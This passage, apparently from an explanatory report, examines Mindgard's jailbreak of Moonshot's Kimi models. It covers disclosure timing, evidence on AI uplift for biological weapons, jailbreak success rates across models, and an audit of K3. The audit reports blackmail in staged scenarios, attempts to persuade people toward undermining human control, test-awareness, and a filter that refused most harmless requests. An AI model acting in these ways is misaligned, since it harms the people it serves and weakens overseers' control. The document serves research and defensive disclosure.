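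None of these policies bound Mindgard, but they show that 47 days was towards the short end of normal practice. Moonshot could fairly have pointed out that two leading teams would have given it until late October.

The reason for the new deadlines supports Mindgard, though. AI has made it easier for several people to find the same flaw independently, so keeping a flaw quiet protects users for less time than it used to. Anthropic reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common. The argument seems to apply at least as well to jailbreaks, since anyone with access to a chatbot can look for one.

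There are also arguments against short deadlines. Software companies told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies unable to meet the new one might stop trying. Because of these concerns, Silvanovich phased in the cuts over more than a year. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

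### What did Mindgard make public?

These deadlines mostly concern technical details, which an attacker could use. Garraghan defended publication by saying that Moonshot had known since July 27 and that key details of the method remained undisclosed. If both claims are true, Mindgard waited 47 days and still revealed less than CERT/CC's policy would have allowed after 45.

But Wullman's account of this defence is ambiguous. It probably means that Mindgard kept the details from the public, but it could mean that the July email left them out. If so, Moonshot would have had trouble reproducing the jailbreak, let alone fixing it, and the 47 days would count for much less. Mindgard could settle this by publishing the email with the sensitive parts removed.

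Announcing a jailbreak without the method still carries some risk, because people with bad intentions learn from it that Kimi is worth attacking. The added risk is probably small, since people who follow AI already know that determined users can jailbreak most models, and they would still have to find the method themselves.

The announcement also let businesses that had built products on K2.6 add their own filters, limit what the model could do or switch to another one. They couldn't have done this if only Mindgard and Moonshot had known about the problem. Mindgard gained publicity too, but its commercial motive doesn't make the warning less useful to these businesses.

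CERT/CC cautions against "gratuitously announcing vulnerabilities" when there is no evidence that anyone is exploiting them. Mindgard's post doesn't seem gratuitous, since it followed two unanswered emails.

### Could Mindgard have reached Moonshot another way?

The stronger criticism of Mindgard is that it could have done more to get an answer. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a researcher who gets no response from a company can tell it that publication is coming and then publish, or ask CERT/CC for help reaching it. Anthropic's policy at the time was to involve an outside coordinator after 30 days of silence, and from January 2027 it will aim to do so after 15. Under those limits, Mindgard would have turned to a coordinator on August 26 or August 11, respectively, well before it published.

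The news reports mention two emails about a week apart. Mindgard may or may not have tried again in the roughly 40 days that followed. The reports do not mention a coordinator or a final notice to Moonshot.

Mindgard tried much harder to reach the company in the Cursor case. It wrote to the company's security address, asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact, submitted the flaw through a programme that pays researchers for reports, and approached the company's leaders. It published on July 14, 2026, 211 days after its first report. More patience was appropriate there because Mindgard was going to reveal exactly how the flaw worked. Still, some of the same steps would have taken little effort in Moonshot's case. Moonshot responded once the BBC got in touch, which suggests a message through another channel might have worked earlier.

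This criticism concerns how Mindgard prepared for publication and doesn't show that it should have stayed silent. By Mindgard's account, Moonshot had already received a warning and a reminder, and a third message might have had no more effect.

### Why jailbreaks don't fit the usual rules

The deadlines are based on the assumption that the maker can fix a flaw and users can then install the fix. A flaw in Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming tool, shows how this normally works. It has a public identifier, CVE-2026-17534, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Someone who influenced which web address the tool opened could make it contact machines on a private network. Rapid7, a security company, lists the severity as 5.5 out of 10 and the affected versions as those before 0.27.0. Users can check their version number and update.

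A jailbreak has no equivalent of a patch like version 0.27.0, because no faulty line of code causes it. Moonshot could train Kimi to refuse Mindgard's exact input, but a slightly different one might still work. Moonshot could also add a filter that catches both, but outsiders couldn't easily confirm that it catches all similar inputs.

Even with ordinary software, people argue about whether a repair is complete. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often has to exchange several messages with a company before they agree. Project Zero's new policy avoids this problem by publishing on a fixed day whether or not they agree. That would be a bad rule for a dangerous jailbreak method, because readers might be able to use it immediately.

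Developers do not always accept that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks, one of which worked on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek replied that the report described a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. It also said the supposedly secret information its model had revealed was made up.

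DeepSeek had a point, since a jailbreak by itself doesn't let anyone break into the company's computers. CERT/CC likewise considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, though it warned that people could use them to get instructions about weapons or malware. Several companies changed their services in response. CERT/CC's notice has a case number but no CVE identifier, so CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks worth coordinating on but didn't quite treat them as standard software flaws.

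Mindgard reported both kinds of problem. Its claim that hackers could run code through K2.6, if correct, describes an ordinary security flaw. Moonshot could change its sandbox and test whether the same attack still worked, so a deadline of 45 or 90 days makes sense. A deadline makes less sense for the weapons advice, because nobody can say exactly what would count as a complete fix.

Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, has tried to draw the line by how much harm a flaw could do. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves advance warning in the style of computer security for problems that meet three conditions:

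- people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable
- malicious people could soon use it to cause real harm, with meaningful uplift
- a specific and feasible technical fix exists.

Transluce expects most weaknesses in safeguards to fall outside this group and treats them as behavioural flaws. It makes exceptions for a few severe ones, such as "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of request, and weaknesses involving biological or hacking capabilities. Kimi's advice on biological weapons seems to be one of these exceptions, so Mindgard was right to warn Moonshot first. The condition about a fix is harder to apply, because a new filter on Moonshot's service would not affect downloaded copies of Kimi.

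### Open weights change what waiting can achieve

Anyone could already download K2.6 when Mindgard wrote to Moonshot. K3's weights came out that same day, which UK AISI and CAISI had previously given as the planned deadline.

A warning before that day might have been more useful than any amount of notice after it, because Moonshot could still have delayed the release. K3 had come out only on July 16, so Mindgard had at most 11 days to jailbreak K3 Swarm, check the result and write to Moonshot. Nobody has reported which day the jailbreak succeeded. If Mindgard had its result by, say, July 20, it should have sent a short warning at once and followed up with the details. Moonshot might not have read that email either, and a company about to release a major model would be reluctant to stop because of one message.

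Waiting to disclose a jailbreak gives the developer time to protect every user if it alone hosts the model, but only its own customers if the model is open-weight, because it can't change the copies other people already have. This weakens the case for keeping quiet about a jailbreak's existence for months, though not the case for keeping the method secret. Mindgard's choice to announce the problem and hold back the method was therefore reasonable for Kimi, even though the usual practice is to publish everything eventually.

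### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI models

On August 3, about the day of Mindgard's reminder, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) published *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that people who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about them, and they want AI to have a disclosure system like the one computer security developed over decades. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests how easily attackers can jailbreak models, so he has experience of the problem and an interest in the solution.

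Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. That is a good reason to build a better reporting system for hosted models. The argument is less convincing for open-weight models, though a warning could still help a developer protect its own service and train its next model.

An earlier plan described in more detail the institutions that AI would need. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper by 34 authors that called for standard reports, protections for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a shared centre to coordinate disclosure. The centre would track known flaws and what developers were doing about them. Appel argues for the centre because flaws are often "transferable", meaning that models with similar training data or designs can share them (Stanford HAI, *A Framework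 to Report AI's Flaws*).

The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, as the 2025 jailbreaks that affected eight companies did. Mindgard's may too, since Garraghan said that the firm had seen similar problems in American models. If it does, emailing only Moonshot would leave the other developers unaware.

FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool for reporting AI flaws, now provides part of the reporting system. It accepts reports of safety problems that ordinary security forms may not cover. Its creators drew on an exercise with hundreds of red-teamers at the hacking conference DEF CON, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A standard form could have made Mindgard's report easier for Moonshot to recognise and assess, but only if someone at Moonshot was checking for such reports.

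A coordination centre would probably have helped more. It could have kept trying to contact Moonshot and recorded the dates independently, so the public would not have to rely on Mindgard's account. But it could not have made Moonshot reply, and it would have had to work alongside China's rules on reporting software flaws.

It could also have warned the other companies that offer K3, which an email to Moonshot would not have reached.

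## Would such answers help someone make a biological weapon?

Trials of AI models from mid-2025 suggest they would probably not be enough for someone without laboratory experience. Newer models are better at biology, and trained scientists may get more out of them. Mindgard's findings can't settle how much Kimi would help, because a model's willingness to answer doesn't by itself raise the risk of an attack. Four more things have to be true:

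- the answer is accurate
- it adds to what the person could have found with a search engine
- the person can act on it
- the necessary materials, practical skill and secrecy are within reach.

If any of these is false, the answer brings nobody closer to a weapon.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference a model's help makes. Measuring it requires a comparison, usually between people who have a model and people who have only the internet. An answer gives no uplift if it is confident nonsense, or if it is true but easy for anyone to find.

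Tech Against Terrorism applied this idea in its benchmark of single questions without jailbreaks. The pilot tested 27 models, including Kimi, on 26 of the 152 types of misuse on the organisation's list. Testers made each request with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. To estimate what a model added, they had software run equivalent web searches and graded the difference between the search results and the model's answer.

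Around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find by searching. The models refused 57 percent of requests outright and answered another 15 percent after warning the user. They complied with 17 percent of requests with a stated harmful purpose and 42 percent of those with a stated research purpose, although the technical content was the same.

So a jailbreak is often unnecessary. But the benchmark covers many kinds of terrorism, and the most detailed dangerous answers concerned explosives rather than biology. Nobody tried to carry out the advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used a stricter definition that counts uplift as real only when a beginner becomes competent at the practical work.

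### Are the answers accurate?

AI models can beat specialists at written biology questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which is hard because test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. With four statements, a random guess would be right one time in 16. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the experts' average score as 22 percent.

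Models also do well on longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on work that combines biology and programming, and the leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to carry out a common procedure successfully. The researchers left refusals out of their analysis, so the scores reflect what models can do once they agree to help, which is the relevant measure for a jailbroken model.

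In October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. AI models' ability in biology is uneven, though. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that models tested by UK AISI had improved at biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

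These results don't show whether what Kimi wrote for Mindgard was accurate, and no news report mentions a biologist checking it.

There is some doubt about which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi users' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, and showed them Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and nothing suggests that Mindgard's requests were among those passed on. But Anthropic says it observed Moonshot extracting Claude's answers on a large scale between May and July 2026, a period that overlaps with Mindgard's tests. Mindgard could remove this doubt for K2.6 by repeating its jailbreak on a downloaded copy.

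### Do they add to what a search would find?

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models can add a lot to what novices can do with the internet alone. They gave 57 biology novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025. With the models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers' figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

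On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with the models and 5 percent without them. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. This comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models made no clear difference on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding and digesting the right information, and the models would be less useful to someone who already knew where to look.

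Almost 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. This suggests that for many questions of this kind, a jailbreak of Kimi would give people little they couldn't get from other models, though those models may still have refused some requests.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on a larger trial with more reassuring results. The trial divided 527 red teams into three groups, and 67 experts graded the results without knowing which group had produced them. Overall, the uplift was below the researchers' threshold for concern, and biology was the least worrying of the four CBRN areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

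The same paper lists results from earlier trials, including a 2025 Anthropic trial that measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These findings may be compatible, since a model can provide real help that still falls below a threshold for concern. The conclusion depends heavily on the task and on where researchers set the threshold.

Nobody has reported how much of each Kimi answer a competent person could have found online in the same time. Mindgard or an independent expert would have to check this.

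### Can a beginner act on them?

Solving a problem on a computer is different from making something in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

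The models were the best available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mid-2025. They ran without filters for dangerous subjects, so using them was somewhat like using a jailbroken model.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. People with AI still tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

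The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and because so few people did, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result still counts against very large effects, because the trial would have detected it if mid-2025 models had turned most beginners into competent virologists.

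Sceptics see these results as confirmation that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Beginners may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

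In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, have since given another explanation for some of the failures. They studied the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, and found that many people who had requested the right materials had also requested others, then used the wrong ones. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the problem. But only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 percent.

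The models had often given bad advice about those choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices still failed, so better advice would not have removed the practical obstacle. The people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the practical stage.

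*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that sceptics treat very different skills as one. SecureBio estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a full procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills.

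AI could be most useful for the skills that take longest to learn. A beginner can practise handling equipment without a model, but a model can suggest why an experiment failed, which is the kind of troubleshooting the virology test measures. Its suggestions depend on what the beginner reports, however, and 40 percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never showed a model a photograph of their work.

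The trial partly supports both sides. Basic skills are easier to learn than many people assume, but combining them is still hard. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Yet about 95 percent of all participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

People with some training may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that basic university-level training in biology helps people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly do design work themselves, and that experts could use them to try many more designs. A trial that includes only novices can't measure how much AI helps people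 with training.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and conclude that models could already guide motivated people through developing a biological weapon. Their RAND paper relies on examples of model responses. The laboratory trial is better evidence about what beginners can do with that guidance, though some attackers might be more skilled or determined than its participants.

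Mindgard's tests provide no evidence on this premise, because its researchers only had to get an answer and not use it.

### Are the materials and secrecy within reach?

Public trials provide the least evidence about the last premise. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so they did not test whether a beginner could obtain them. Zhang and colleagues' participants worked only on computers. An attacker would also have to avoid attracting attention from suppliers, neighbours and the police, perhaps for months.

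AI might help with some of this. Suppliers of genetic material check orders for dangerous sequences, and one ABC-Bench task tests whether an AI agent could get around such checks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the agents outperformed the median human expert. This was a computer exercise, so it doesn't show that a real supplier would have filled the order.

Forecasters expect these other obstacles to matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they considered an outbreak caused by people twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. The risk rises much less than the success rate, presumably because laboratory skill is only one requirement and because outbreaks can also come from experts or accidents. Even a doubling would be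 serious, though these figures are judgements rather than measurements.

Kimi's open weights matter most for secrecy, because Moonshot can't see what people ask a downloaded copy. This removes one chance to notice someone planning a weapon before the laboratory work begins, though it doesn't make that work any easier to hide.

### What do developers conclude about their newest models?

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it added stronger restrictions on biology to Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. Anthropic is uncertain whether the new models can help make a weapon. That uncertainty matters because developers had to rely on such tests to rule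 out the danger.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about Beam, an open-weight model the company released in November, rating its biological risk as "Limited". Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models, including K2.6 and K3. It also ran a small planning trial with novices that compared Beam with K3, but the trial involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant.

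A "Limited" rating means that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. If K3 is dangerous, a new model could be equally dangerous and still be rated "Limited", the lowest rating. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model added little, even as the total risk from open models kept rising.

### Is anyone trying to use AI this way?

Anthropic's report is the best public evidence of demand, because the company can see what people ask its models to do. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons.

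| Research | What Claude contributed | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing, and code for the platform that served the researchers | Blocked the original requests |
| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour, using Claude Opus 5 | Did not block the work |
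| Cataloguing venoms and designing related molecules, with medicines as the stated aim | Help building the catalogue and the design software | Largely did not block the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports | Largely did not block the work |

These people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. The company also does not take the cases as a sign that Claude is about to enable an attack. It found about 35 research projects when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science.

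The cases do show that some professional researchers want access to leading AI models badly enough to disguise their location, use resellers and hide the purpose of their work. They already have the training that the novices in the trials lacked, and some probably have the laboratories and materials too. AI mainly helps them work faster. In the bird flu case, where Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 did the work, Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical.

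The report doesn't show how many untrained people ask for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic chose the most notable cases for the report, and it expects its safeguards to stop most people who state a harmful purpose openly. However, Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. That doesn't mean that AI caused the deaths or that the attackers wanted biological weapons.

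Anthropic has an interest in how people read its findings, because it sells advanced biology tools and recommends giving vetted users access to such tools. But the first case is relevant to Kimi because, after Claude blocked the virus research, the platform's operators changed their software to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, which Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic's safeguards made its own service harder to misuse, but the researchers could get help elsewhere, and a capable model with weak safeguards would be an obvious choice.

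## Is Kimi easier to jailbreak than other models, and did the next version fix it?

Kimi seems no easier to jailbreak than other leading open-weight models, but easier than the best-protected American ones. This comparison is rough because few tests have used the same attacks on all of them. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had a "high refusal rate" in internal tests, yet Mindgard jailbroke two of them. Tests of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, show that the new version did not fix the problem. They also show how a model can have a high refusal rate and still be jailbroken.

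### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Moonshot cited a refusal rate, while Mindgard reported an attack success rate. FAR.AI measured both for K3.1 Pro in November. According to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, the model answered 0.3 percent of harmful requests made directly and up to 99.4 percent under attack.

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, K3.1 Pro would therefore answer about 3 in the first test and as many as 994 in the second. Moonshot could truthfully report a refusal rate of 99.7 percent for a model that answers almost every harmful request under the most effective attack. The words "up to" mean that 994 is the worst result, and other attacks might get fewer answers. The worst result is still the one to plan for, because attackers can use the best method they know.

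These figures don't prove that K2.6 and K3 behaved the same way in July. The closest evidence for K3 is Anzen Research's August audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which found that K3 refused 98 percent of harmful requests on Moonshot's own service. This supports Moonshot's statement, though "high" is hard to judge without a figure or a description of the requests Moonshot used.

A refusal rate is still useful because it measures protection against people who ask in plain words and give up after a refusal, which may describe most people who ask a chatbot about weapons on impulse. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon is unlikely to stop at the first refusal. The attack success rate matters more for biological weapons, because a few determined people could do most of the harm.

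A model that refuses every request would score 100 percent on a refusal test but be useless, so a careful test also measures how many harmless requests the model refuses.

### How does Kimi compare with other models?

Like Kimi, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, is much better at refusing direct harmful requests than at resisting attacks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that it blocked every direct harmful request, but that attacks on it succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time.

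In a 2026 test of one jailbreak on 23 models, K3 fully answered about 20 percent of harmful requests with reasoning switched off and none with it on. The DeepSeek models complied almost every time, and the newest Claude models never did. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thinking before it answers, which gives it a chance to notice the trick.

The attack success rates of 20 percent for K3 and 99.4 percent for K3.1 Pro come from different attacks, so they don't show that the newer model is five times easier to jailbreak. An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack, so a strong attack on a well-protected model could succeed as often as a weak attack on a poorly protected one.

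Such a ranking can be badly wrong, as it was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agarwal gave K3 and three other models a fixed set of adversarial requests and scored their answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no harmful help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 0.032, followed by K3 at 0.048, OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.053 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.203. K3's score could come from about 15 fully harmful answers to 313 requests, or from a larger number of answers that each gave a little harmful help.

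Judged by this test alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the safest of the four models, but three months earlier FAR.AI had defeated its safeguards almost every time. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI's attacks were apparently better suited to that model's weaknesses than Agarwal's requests were.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts a test allows at each request and whether graders count any useful hint as a success or require a complete answer. It depends on the requests too, since a model's safeguards may be stronger for chemistry than for hacking. Even if FAR.AI had used identical attacks on K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the success rates are too close to 100 percent to show which model is weaker.

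A fairer method is to measure how much effort a reliable jailbreak takes. FAR.AI did this for four models in July and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hundredfold difference implies that jailbreaking the weakest model would cost about $140 or less.

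Kimi was not one of the four models compared. FAR.AI published its attack on K3.1 Pro a little over two weeks after the model came out, which suggests that Kimi would rank closer to the weaker pair, but how close won't be known until someone tests it in the same way.

Kimi may also have started with a lower refusal rate than other models. Yong and colleagues found that K2.5, the model before K2.6, refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*.

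Part of the difference is between services rather than models, since people normally use Claude and GPT through their developers. After receiving the audit's biology test questions, OpenAI blocked Agarwal's access for what it called "prohibitive biological use". This was a false alarm, since Agarwal was a legitimate researcher, but someone running K3's weights at home would not face this safeguard.

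Garraghan has said that Mindgard found similar problems in American models, and these tests support the view that jailbreaks are not peculiar to Kimi. But the hundredfold difference in cost means that some companies have made jailbreaking much harder than others have.

### What did the Anzen audit find?

Agarwal tested K3 in two setups. Moonshot hosted the first, with reasoning on and a filter checking the traffic. Another company, Together, hosted the second, running the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. The second setup is closer to what someone would get from a downloaded copy.

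| Test of K3 | Moonshot's service, with filter and reasoning | Weights run elsewhere, with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people towards undermining human control | 7% | 95% |

The last three rows cover how the model behaves in difficult situations rather than jailbreaking. They are relevant because they show how much K3's behavior can change with its settings. K3 would seem fairly safe to someone who tested only Moonshot's service, but unreliable to someone who tested only the weights.

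The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the reasoning setting and the company running the model changed at the same time. Separating the causes would take at least two more tests, one with the filter and no reasoning, and one with reasoning and no filter. The test on 23 models suggests that reasoning alone can make K3 much harder to jailbreak, so reasoning may account for a good part of the gap. Testing the weights with reasoning on would be especially useful, since anyone who downloads K3 can leave reasoning on.

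The filter's effect is clearer in the second row. Moonshot's service returned a blank reply to most of the harmless requests, and to 93.1 percent of the questions from a biology test that Agarwal counted as benign. Agarwal attributes the blanks to a separate filter because a model normally refuses in words. The service refused about 175 of the 250 harmless requests (70 percent), compared with 10 for the unfiltered weights.

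So Moonshot was running K3 with protection in August. If anything, its filter blocked too broadly to be practical for a biology student. Anthropic's filter also blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions from the same biology test sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 59 percent.

This finding makes Mindgard's result harder to interpret. Agarwal tested K3 through the programming interface in August, while Mindgard tested K3 Swarm in July. Moonshot may have added the filter after Mindgard's email of July 27, or it may never have applied it to K3 Swarm. Or the filter may have been running and Mindgard got past it. That would make the jailbreak more worrying, because the filter stopped nearly every biology question in Agarwal's test. Moonshot could clear this up by saying when it introduced the filter and which products use it.

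K3 also tended to notice that it was in a test. Agarwal read 100 records of its reasoning, and all of them mentioned the test, with 42 quoting the name of the experiment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a real user, and the same problem could affect Moonshot's internal testing. But recognising the test did not reliably improve K3's behaviour. Without the filter and reasoning, it identified the blackmail scenario as a test 91 percent of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of the runs.

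The broad pattern in the audit is more reliable than its exact percentages. An appendix gives different figures for what appears to be the same refusal test. Anzen published most of its records, but K3's answers to individual questions in the knowledge tests are missing. Agarwal also tested K3 only with single messages, so the audit could not detect safeguards that weaken during a long conversation. Garraghan's remarks suggest that Kimi may have failed this way. Agarwal gave Moonshot little time to respond, inviting a reply on August 6 and publishing four days later without one.

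### What did Moonshot change in K3.1 Pro?

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3 rather than a new model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company put far more computing power into post-training across hundreds of subject areas. Post-training is the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns how to respond. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by November 5.

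As this training went on, the model became steadily better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to computer security material in the general data it used in the middle of training, and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

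It then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux and Node.js, a widely used system for running web programs. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and a rival DeepSeek model.

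| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material kept in | 90.5% |

Removing the security material from the training data had a small effect. Further training with the material raised the score by 57.2 points, and taking it out reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3.

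One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix bugs has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Moonshot also made its cuts after K3's original training, so K3 probably retained what it had already learned about security.

K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test with the security material, but the small cut put it below. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. According to Maier, Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

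But this standard moves as closed models improve, so Moonshot could release models that are better and better at hacking and still keep its promise. An attacker cares about what a model can do, and 81 percent is a high score however well other models perform.

Outsiders can now test the released weights but not the version that scored 90.5 percent, so the size of the reduction depends on Moonshot's own measurement. Publishing the comparison was still useful. The result is more believable because a company that only wanted to look cautious probably wouldn't have chosen a test on which its supposedly weakened model succeeds four times out of five.

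Reducing the model's ability to find flaws also makes it less useful to defenders. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Since the reduction was small, the loss to defenders is probably small too.

Removing data limits what a model can do once its safeguards have failed, but it doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's 99.4 percent figure came after Moonshot made the change. Nobody has reported whether Mindgard's jailbreak works on K3.1 Pro. Mindgard could test this and publish a yes or no without revealing the method.

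### Could Moonshot remove dangerous biology in the same way?

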